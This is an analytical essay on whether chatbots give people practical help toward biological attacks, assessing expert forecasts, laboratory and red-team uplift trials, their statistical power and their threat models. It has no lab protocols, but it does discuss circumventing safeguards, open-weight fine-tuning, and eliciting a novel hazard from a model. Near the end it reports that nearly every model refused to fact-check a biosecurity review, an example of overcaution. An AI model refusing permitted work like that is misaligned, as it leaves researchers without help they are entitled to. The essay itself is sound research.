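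The questions are hard even for specialists. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The two sets of questions were not identical, so it is fairer to compare o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. On that measure, o3 outscored 94% of them.

Survey respondents forecast when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists, which is harder than beating individuals. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then had virologists take the test in teams to establish the score to match, and found that models had already reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates o3's result to April 2025, about two months after the survey closed,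 so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

Part of this error was about what models could already do. Public models had outperformed individual experts on the test for many months before anyone confirmed it, and the respondents had no published scores to consult. The Forecasting Research Institute thought models had probably also reached another of the survey's thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats, although most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

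### What a high score was supposed to mean

Williams and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match the top team of virologists by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

These numbers are consistent only if the experts thought the capability was unlikely to arrive so soon. If someone puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with such a model at 1.5%, they can give the model at most a 20% chance of arriving, even if they think the risk without it is zero, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This limit is exact for one person's forecasts but only approximate for medians. The low overall figure therefore depended partly on a belief about timing that soon proved wrong. By their own reasoning, the experts should have raised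 their estimate towards 1.5% once they learned of o3's score, so their original estimate of the risk was too low.

It is less clear that 1.5% was a sensible estimate of the risk from a model with a high test score. The experts also considered a case in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median risk estimate for that was 1.25%. They therefore thought a model with a high score was at least as dangerous as one that had actually helped untrained people make a virus. The difference between the medians is small and may be noise, and a model that good at virology might also help skilled attackers. Even so, the experts seem to have assumed that a model with a high score would give a great deal of practical help.

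Later forecasters did not seem to share that assumption. In the institute's other study, which began after o3 had passed the threshold, 77 people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though this is a slightly broader event. The samples were different, and the later forecasters may have been counting on safeguards. The experts in the earlier study had lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that AI companies prevented jailbreaking and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Or people may have stopped treating the test as a sign of danger once a model had passed it and nothing had happened.

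Events are unlikely to settle which figure was right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without one would only slightly favour the lower estimate, so researchers need predictions about something they can observe much sooner, such as the result of a trial.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

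Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, when its trial was nearly over. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that, before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks. That was the trial's main outcome, so in this case the trial measured exactly what the experts had been asked to predict.

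The table gives the median forecasts and the figures Active Site assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show the uplift implied by each group's medians, which may differ from what a typical member expected.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
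| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.00 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Active Site's assumptions were further from the result than the median forecast was. They may not have been predictions, because researchers sometimes plan for the effect they want to be able to detect rather than the one they expect. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the work was considerably harder for novices than the pilot tests and consultations with experts had suggested.

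Chance could explain the forecasters' error about unaided novices, but it cannot plausibly explain their error about people with models. If 12% of unaided novices could complete the tasks, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. If the true success rate for people with models had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have been about three in a thousand.

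It is harder to say whether forecasters overestimated the uplift, and the answer depends on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 to a gain of about 7. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians and, narrowly, the superforecasters' 8 points. But as a ratio, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table. Even the narrower interval from the pooled analysis, 0.69 to 2.35, includes the overall forecast of 2.25.

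The two measures differ because so few people succeeded without AI. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% would add only five people in a group of 76. The forecasters were clearly wrong to expect that a quarter of beginners with a chatbot would finish the core tasks, but the results do not rule out their forecast that a chatbot would double a beginner's chances.

### Beginners or chatbots?

Forecasters could overestimate the AI group's success by overrating what beginners can do alone or what the models would add. Their median forecast for this group was about 22 percentage points too high. If they had known that 6.6% of the internet-only group would succeed, and had still expected models to multiply success by 2.25, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group, which removes more than half of the error. If they had instead kept their expected gain of 15 points, they would have predicted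 about 22%, which removes only a quarter of it. Nobody asked the forecasters whether they were thinking in ratios or in points, but either way a substantial part of the error came from overrating what beginners can do without AI.

The virologists expected 30% of beginners to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. Correcting that figure alone would remove between two thirds and nine tenths of their error about the AI group. Their median forecasts implied that the AI group's success rate would be 1.33 times the internet-only group's. That was closer to the observed ratio of 0.79 than any other group's forecast, and it almost matches the pooled analysis's best estimate for the core tasks, 1.32. The virologists may therefore have had the most realistic view of what chatbots add, even though their forecasts of the success rates were the worst. This inference rests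 on the medians of 17 people.

This is a surprising mistake for virologists to make. They may know the basic techniques so well that they forget how long it took to learn them. They may also have been picturing the beginners they know, who are students with a supervisor to ask. Parry and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Unaided participants did much better at cell culture than Active Site had expected, so beginners were not worse at every task than the experts believed. METR says novices' ability was a major point of disagreement before the trial, and counts the new baseline as one of the trial's two main contributions. Researchers now have some idea of how many people succeed without AI, which will make a 15-point gain in a future study easier to interpret.

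Hong and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the high forecasts, citing research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. If the experts did so here, their judgement would still have been inflated, but by a habit of expecting interventions to work rather than by a particular fear of AI. They might equally have overestimated the help from a new textbook or training course, had they been asked about one.

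### Why the errors went in opposite directions

The experts' forecasts for the virology test were too low. Discounting whatever experts say about AI and biology, based on the laboratory trial alone, would have made those forecasts worse.

The two mistakes may be connected. By August 2025, anyone who followed the subject could have known that o3 outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting. A human with that record would probably make a useful tutor, and experts could reasonably guess that a chatbot would too. METR's account supports this reading, since it concludes that the trial points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

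A model's test scores are an imperfect guide to how much practical help it gives. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language and include the information needed to answer them, while beginners have to write their own questions and judge the answers. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the cloning transcripts also shows that a high score in virology did not guarantee sound help, even on a step that required no manual skill.

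On this account, experts were slow to recognise how much the models knew and then overestimated how much of that knowledge a beginner could use. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The institute surveyed different people in the two studies, and Parry and colleagues do not report how much weight their forecasters gave to test scores.

The experts' errors in either direction could matter for policy. A developer that relied on the 2025 timelines would have prepared its safeguards years too late for models with expert-level knowledge of virology. The forecasts for the trial would have led a regulator to overestimate what beginners could do, by suggesting that more than a quarter of them could complete the core laboratory tasks with mid-2025 chatbots.

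### Did superforecasters judge better?

The superforecasters predicted the two success rates most accurately, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists were furthest off. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial whose answers were known, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being accurate and informative. Of the 15 people with the best scores, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

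The evidence for a real difference between the groups is weak. None of the comparisons that Parry and colleagues report was significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance was the difference between virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for people with models (p = 0.065). Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave p-values of 0.24 for people with models and 0.73 for people without. These were t-tests, which compare means, so a few very high forecasts could have obscured a difference that is visible in the medians.

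Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their data, and the three groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of them. The researchers call this order "robust", which seems generous, since the order could have been different in up to a quarter of the samples.

The biggest problem is that the forecasters were all predicting one trial, and more forecasters would not have solved it. The 12 questions concerned the same 153 participants in the same laboratory. Anyone inclined to give low numbers would have done well on most of the questions, but badly if the trial had found a large effect.

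An earlier tournament suggests that superforecasters do lean this way on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to make predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI progress, and in every case AI did better than the forecasters had thought likely. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while specialists had given 8.6%.

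Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the existing trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favours people who expect little to happen. Expecting little worked well for predicting how much chatbots would help in Active Site's laboratory, but badly for predicting how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters' success with the trial is therefore a poor reason to trust their views on what the next models can do.

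The tournament also gives little support to the idea that good short-term forecasters have better views on catastrophe. The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

### How the result changed estimates of the risk

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

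This change is small for people who had just learned that their forecasts for beginners with chatbots were off by a factor of about five. It is also small compared with the disagreement among them. In the original survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The range was considerably narrower in the second survey, but by then people had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may have come from moving towards the group.

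A modest response was reasonable. The forecast's definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices and chatbots. The trial tested models from 2025, while the forecast was for 2028. An attacker also has to do much more than grow a virus. Forecasters made larger cuts to their estimates of how many novices could carry out a full procedure for producing a virus, so they seem to have accepted the trial's result but judged that the overall risk depended mostly on other things.

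Their answers about hypothetical trials follow the same reasoning. One question asked them to suppose that a later study found that 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a separate question, where half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

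Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, found a steeper relationship. Luca Righetti, a co-author of both the Active Site trial and the institute's survey of 46 experts, estimated the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. His model multiplies the number of people with the right skills by the share who would try, the share who would avoid being stopped, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. The model defines its danger threshold by trial results. AI would have to enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and help people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would rate "satisfactory". Righetti estimated that meeting both conditions would raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%.

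Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their 90% range for the higher figure was 0.1% to 3.3%. They were responding to Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

The median forecasts implied a 15-point gain, above the 10-point laboratory threshold that Righetti considered dangerous, though on easier work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Even on these easier tasks, the data suggest a gain of no more than about 7 points. Experts therefore appear to have overestimated how much the chatbots of mid-2025 would help beginners like these, by enough to predict a worrying result where the trial produced a fairly reassuring one.

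The forecasters may now have overcorrected. In the second survey, they predicted that 7% of people with access to models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a spread equal to about one participant in a group of 77. They probably agreed so closely more because they had just been shown the 5.2% figure than because they knew anything about future models. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, but it does not appear to have published a repeat by early December 2026, so nobody can score these predictions yet.

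## Could the trials have detected a real effect?

Active Site's result was precise enough to rule out the 15-point gain that forecasters expected, but not a doubling of a beginner's chances. Chatbots may have helped, with the trials too small to show it. RAND, OpenAI and Active Site published enough to check whether their trials were too small, and most of the power and interval figures below are calculated from their published results. Meta and Anthropic published too little about their 2024 trials for the same calculations.

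### RAND's 12 teams

The eight teams with a model scored 0.22 points below the four without. The t-value that Mouton and colleagues reported implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. Comparing teams only with others that had the same scenario widens the interval slightly, to −1.4 to +1.0.

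A gain of 0.8 points is a tenth of the scale's range. It would lift the internet-only average to 4.3, still far below the 7 needed for a "satisfactory" plan. Despite its small size, the study could rule out that the model turned typical plans into good ones, but not that it fixed a flaw or two.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. An observed difference of that size would have been just about significant. But if the true difference had been one point, the observed difference would have fallen below one point about half the time by chance, so the power to detect it was only about 50%. For 80% power, the true difference would have had to be about 1.4 points.

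### OpenAI's groups of 25

OpenAI compared 25 experts with GPT-4 to 25 without it, and did the same with students. With groups this size, a one-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If the effect were that large, the average person with GPT-4 would outscore about three quarters of the people without it.

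The 80% power figure doesn't account for the disputed correction for multiple tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 of its tests, its power to detect the same effect was only about 25%, and the effect would have had to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the power to reach 80%.

According to the footnote that Marcus seized on, the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without a correction. This allows a rough estimate of how many points the uplift could have been. If the footnote refers to the experts, who gained 0.88 points, then with 25 people in each group the gain could be significant only if its standard error was no more than about 0.52. The top of the 95% interval would then be at most 1.9 points. On that reading, OpenAI should have written "at most about two points out of ten" instead of "at most a mild uplift".

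### Nine successes at Active Site

Of the three trials, only Active Site's had a published power calculation. Hong and colleagues simulated the three core tasks before the trial and concluded that about 75 people per group would give 90% power.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
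| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the simulation, the models helped most with cloning, but in the trial they did not help with it. The simulated gain was smallest in cell culture, where the models seemed to help most in the trial. The simulation's cell-culture figure for unaided people was almost exactly right, which is odd because the paper's discussion describes that baseline as much higher than anticipated.

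Low success rates in cloning and virus production created a floor effect that removed most of the trial's statistical power. The plan assumed that about 45 people would complete all three tasks, 14 without models and 31 with them, but only nine did. With nine successes, the result would have been significant only if at least eight had been in the AI group.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the 6.6% success rate they had observed in the internet-only group. They estimated power of about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and about 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. They had planned for an odds ratio of 2.9. These power estimates may be too high, because the trial used Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when successes are rare. Redoing the calculation with that test gives about 24% and 59%.

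Even in cell culture, where more than half of each group succeeded and a floor effect was therefore not the problem, the trial had only about a 50% chance of detecting a gain as large as the 13.5 points it observed.

A new trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. At Active Site's cost per person, the trial would cost nearly $9 million.

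### How far a null result should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should change someone's mind. If there were 200 trials like Active Site's, the model might double the odds of success in 100 of them and have no effect in the other 100. With 36% power and a 5% false positive rate, 64 of the first 100 trials and 95 of the second 100 would return a null result. Of these 159 null results, 64, or 40%, would come from trials where the model worked. Someone who began by thinking a doubling was as likely as no effect should therefore still give it a 40% chance after one null result.

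| Power | Chance of a null result if the effect is real | Belief in the effect, starting from 50% | Belief in the effect, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 64% | 40% | 73% |
| 73% | 27% | 22% | 53% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The bottom row shows the trial Active Site planned. The top row is close to the trial it ran, if the effect that matters is a doubling of the odds. A reader who was fairly sure beforehand that chatbots help, and who updated correctly on the result, would still be fairly sure afterwards.

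But the size and direction of the difference matter even when a result is null. A null result counts more heavily against a large effect if the AI group did slightly worse than if it narrowly missed a significant improvement. In Active Site's trial the AI group did slightly worse, with four successes against five for the group without models. Given that split, someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling of the odds of success equally likely would put the probability of a doubling at about 30%, rather than the 40% implied by the null result alone. For a tripling, the figure is 14% rather than 22%. The other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better, would move that person part of the way back towards a modest effect.

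### When the average is the wrong thing to measure

All these calculations concern averages or overall success rates, but a biological attack needs only one capable person or group. Suppose a model raises the scores of two people out of 50 from 3 to 9 and does nothing for the rest. The average would rise by 0.24 points, which is almost exactly what OpenAI's students gained and would not seem alarming.

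OpenAI saw this problem and also counted how many people scored above a worrying level. For experts, OpenAI called the increase in this count across all five tasks moderately large, though it was not statistically significant. Even with this measure, a small trial may not be able to distinguish a real effect from chance. If two of 50 people with a model reach the level and none of 50 without it do, chance alone would put both in the model group about a quarter of the time.

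Researchers can also check whether a model helps some kinds of people more than others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing these subgroups in advance, since an average can hide harm to some of them. It also warns that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself, and none of the early trials had nearly that many.

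Increases in rare events are even harder to detect. Suppose one in 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed unaided, and two in 1,000 would succeed with a chatbot. If a successful attack killed 100,000 people, the chatbot would add 100 expected deaths for every person who tried. A trial would need more than 18,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in success rates.

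The historical record cannot replace such a trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cites a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of them, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties. Zero out of 89 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so these figures could not show whether AI had raised the rate from, say, 1% to 2%.

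This is a good reason not to treat a trial as conclusive about catastrophic risk, but it is weak as an argument about chatbots in particular, because it applies just as well to search engines, textbooks and biology degrees. Anyone who relies on it has to estimate and defend how many people would try and how much the model would help them.

### Getting more out of a small trial

The simplest improvement is an equivalence test, which can rule out an effect of a stated size. With this test, RAND's results would rule out a gain of 0.8 points (p = 0.025, one-sided). Active Site's main result would rule out the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested as an example, but not a doubling.

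These are after-the-fact tests against thresholds that neither team had chosen. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should set the effect size that matters before they analyse the data, and consider equivalence tests when they expect little or no effect. But OpenAI said it did not know what level of uplift would be dangerous, and a developer testing its own model has a reason to choose a high threshold. An equivalence test would also need a large sample, about 500 people in each group, to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling from 6.6% if the models had no effect.

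Hong and colleagues recovered some of the lost statistical power by pooling the tasks, which gave an estimated 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with an upper limit of 2.62. Pooling works only if the tasks are similar enough that success at one is informative about another, but the chatbots seem, from the transcripts, to have been useful for cell culture and misleading for cloning. The statistical model also makes mild assumptions about which effects are plausible, and these influence the estimate more when there are few successes.

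The uplift across a whole project could also exceed the limit for a single task. If a project had three independent stages and a model raised the chance of success 1.42-fold at each, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. Real stages are not independent, because the same able people tend to pass all of them, and the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. Still, it would be a mistake to quote "2.6-fold at most" as a limit on how much a model could help an attacker.

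Measuring progress step by step uses more of the data, since everyone who starts a task contributes something. Hong and colleagues added the 22 smaller steps because the registered milestones came too late in the tasks to separate people who had made a good start from people who had made none. They argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible for someone with unlimited time, but the argument fails if the last step is the real obstacle, as it may have been in cloning, where the AI group led at every step except completion.

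### Fixed rules for deciding

Amazon and Nemesys Insights proposed a more formal approach in July 2026, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their study had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Each domain had three groups. One never had the model, one had it from the start, and one got it on the second day to revise its plans. This let the researchers estimate separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an old one.

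Under the framework, uplift is "material" only if the gain on a single measure is both statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of that measure's range. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Uplift was material only in the radiological domain. Amazon added safeguards there, and in a retest the model was below the thresholds.

The rule is clear, and the researchers committed to it in advance, which most earlier trials did not do. But it is much better at confirming uplift than at ruling it out. If a model's true effect is exactly 10% of the range, chance will put the measured gain below 10% in about half of all studies, and the rule will miss the effect. The significance tests and the second comparison can only make a miss more likely. The biology comparison for new plans had 49 participants with the model and 90 without. If the correction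 covered about 30 measures, the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power was about 0.7 standard deviations, no better than OpenAI's uncorrected test in 2024. The finding of "no material uplift" in biology is therefore weaker than the size of the study suggests.

The framework separately tests whether plans made with the model are likely to work, by comparing experts' estimates with the record of past plots. For mass casualties from biological weapons, the limit was 4%, and the plans scored 2.6%. The limit is based on 89 past plots, four of which caused ten or more casualties. With so few cases, the 95% interval around the 4% runs from about 1% to 11%, so the comparison is weak evidence.

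The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials advise planning for a more realistic effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody has good earlier estimates. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at their 0.005 significance threshold takes roughly 170 to 300 people in each group. Active Site's trial would have had only about 55% power at that threshold even if every planning assumption had been right. The guidelines make the threshold matter less by grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of significant or not. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

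Another weakness is that readers often cannot tell how much evidence a null result provides. STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, addresses this. Developers who follow it state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how uncertain their results are, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. They may leave out sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and vouches for the work. Meta's report on Llama 3, which gives no numbers for its finding of "no significant uplift", would fail several of these requirements.

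The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. It covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was, so a company could get full marks for a perfectly described trial with ten people. Such reporting would still be progress, because readers could see how small the trial was.

### What low power does not excuse

None of this is evidence that chatbots helped. Every null result in the Bayes table lowers the reader's belief in the effect, though low power makes the drop smaller. Someone who dismisses the trials as too small can reasonably keep most of their initial belief, but then has to explain what it was based on. In 2023 it was based largely on a classroom exercise, transcripts and private briefings.

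The same objection applies to positive results from small trials. With 25 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant on a one-sided test. If the true effect were 0.2, any significant result in favour of the model would be more than twice the true effect. A reader who dismisses RAND's averages because there were only 12 teams can't consistently rely on the fourfold difference that Marcus found in OpenAI's formulation task, which was based on five experts.

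## Did the trials test the right threat?

One objection to the null results rests on two premises. The first is that a trial is informative about a danger only if its participants, task, model and time limit resemble those of the attack people fear. The second is that those in the trials so far did not. If both premises are true, the null results are weak evidence about the danger, even when a trial is large enough to give a narrow confidence interval.

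Many specialists accept something like the first premise. Walsh wrote that the RAND and OpenAI results should not be considered conclusive because a study's design influences what it finds. Peppin and colleagues called for more precise threat models and for tests under realistic conditions. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviewed hundreds of papers, focusing on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. If a trial found that a model adds ten percentage points to a success rate, estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people would attempt an attack and what else could stop them.

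The first premise, though, is too strong as stated. No ethical trial will closely resemble a biological attack, but a trial can still be informative if researchers know in which direction the differences bias the result. If beginners fail in a well-stocked laboratory, they would presumably fail in a garage too. It also helps to distinguish the success rate from the uplift, which is the gap in success rates between the groups with and without AI. Supplying a laboratory makes success more likely in both groups but may not change that gap.

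### Novices or trained scientists

The warnings of 2023 were mostly about untrained people, and both laboratory trials recruited beginners. Some critics think this was a mistake, because trained people would reach a dangerous level of ability first. Suppose making a virus takes 100 pieces of knowledge and skill, of which a biologist has 95 and a beginner has 10. A model that supplied five missing pieces would give the biologist everything needed and leave the beginner with 15. A trial of beginners would not detect this increase in danger.

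Some past attackers were not novices. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, was a biodefence researcher.

An expert who already has everything needed for an attack gains nothing essential from a chatbot and so doesn't add to its marginal risk. The people to worry about are those who fall just short. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. States may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more when combined with their staff and equipment.

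OpenAI's 2024 trial included experts, who gained more than the students but also had a model that did not refuse. Later trials have found clearer gains for experts, so trials limited to novices probably understate the danger from trained people.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti's model of attacks by individuals and very small groups includes about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. If one in a million people in each group wanted to start an epidemic, that would be about 220 people without such a PhD and probably none with one.

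In Righetti's model, a PhD who can make a virus is about ten times as likely to attempt it in a given year as a graduate who can. The table compares a scenario without advanced AI to one where AI is an effective coach for both laboratory work and planning. The last two columns are products of Righetti's rounded figures and do not account for attackers who would be caught.

| Group | Able to make a virus | Able with an AI coach | Attempts by able people per 1,000 years | Attempts with an AI coach |
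|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20% | 40% | 9 | 18 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 1% | 11% | 6 | 132 |
| Everyone else | 0.1% | 1% | 2 | 40 |

On these figures, PhDs account for about half of the attempts without AI but only a tenth with it. Both sides of the debate are therefore partly right. Experts are the larger concern while AI is bad at teaching novices, but novices would be if it became good at teaching them.

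The novice trials tested the change that would add the most risk. If PhDs gained as much as Righetti assumes and nobody else gained anything, attempts would rise by about half, from 17 to 26 per 1,000 years. If everyone gained, attempts would rise elevenfold. A null result for novices is evidence against the elevenfold rise but does not rule out the smaller one. But the attempt rates are largely guesswork, and higher rates for experts would make the smaller increase matter more.

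*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states.

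### Which part of an attack

No trial has covered a whole attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers, divides a biological attack into eight steps, from choosing the type of weapon to protecting oneself and getting past defences. The study assigned participants an agent and a target, so it could not show whether a model would help someone choose them. RAND's teams only planned an attack, and Active Site's participants only did laboratory work.

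A laboratory trial can be informative without testing every step of an attack, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If beginners with a chatbot can't produce a virus, it doesn't matter how well the chatbot could advise them on releasing it. But an attacker might not need to produce anything. Righetti lists theft and existing suppliers as separate ways of getting an agent, and a laboratory trial doesn't test either.

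Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a laboratory trial may overestimate uplift if its task is too simple or if it supplies equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. Active Site's trial used a relatively simple virus and a fully stocked laboratory, so the participants' success rates overstate what they could have done on their own. This makes their failures more reassuring. The effect on uplift is less clear, because a chatbot might have helped people find suppliers and set up a laboratory, which the trial would have missed.

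OpenAI distinguished between a model giving more people access to known threats and a model helping someone create a new one. It tested only access, because language models at the time were best at bringing together existing information. OpenAI thought models were unlikely to help create new threats before making known ones more accessible.

The trials could understate the danger considerably because they left out new threats. Righetti estimated that an effective AI coach would raise expected deaths from attacks by individuals and very small groups to 14,000 a year, or to 50,000 if AI also helped people identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. This is still mostly a concern about the future, since Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

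In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) ran a small test of whether a model could reveal an unfamiliar hazard: mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. A report warning that they could be catastrophic was about to be published. All 43 people who wrote that report and an accompanying article had initially been sceptical, so the danger was not obvious even to leading biologists.

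Before the report came out, Esvelt gave 12 people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two could use only the web. The people with Claude averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the other two averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Claude's answers had misled many participants into thinking the bacterium could not grow.

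The control group had only two people, so the difference between the averages is almost worthless as evidence. Comparing the participants with Esvelt, who already knew the answer, is more revealing. He questioned the same model, Sonnet, while trying not to give hints, and its summary scored 80.2. When he did the same with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it scored 5. Sonnet could evidently reason about the hazard, but only for someone who kept challenging its first answers.

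This result suggests that a trial can understate a model's abilities if its users don't know what to look for. It does not show that the model endangered anyone, because a person who already knows about a threat doesn't need a chatbot to reveal it. Esvelt also acknowledged that his prompts might have given something away. Claude graded the answers using a scoring guide based on the report.

### Which model, and for how long

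If a model refuses requests during a trial, as in RAND's study, the trial may understate the danger from an unrestricted model. Active Site turned off the classifiers, so its trial may overstate the danger from the product on sale. Safeguards can also block a lot of legitimate work. When Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point.

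An attacker could also download an open-weight model and train it further on biology. Neither RAND nor Active Site tested such a model. They also didn't test AI agents that coordinate specialised biological software and automated laboratories across a whole project, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes as an emerging risk. The trials' results may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could do today.

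The time limits ranged from one hour in Esvelt's test to eight weeks at Active Site. OpenAI has concluded that an attacker would need to question a model repeatedly for weeks or months, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. By that standard, the tests that lasted a few hours were much too short, while RAND's seven weeks and Active Site's eight were at the low end. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need to run longer to establish how many novices would succeed without AI.

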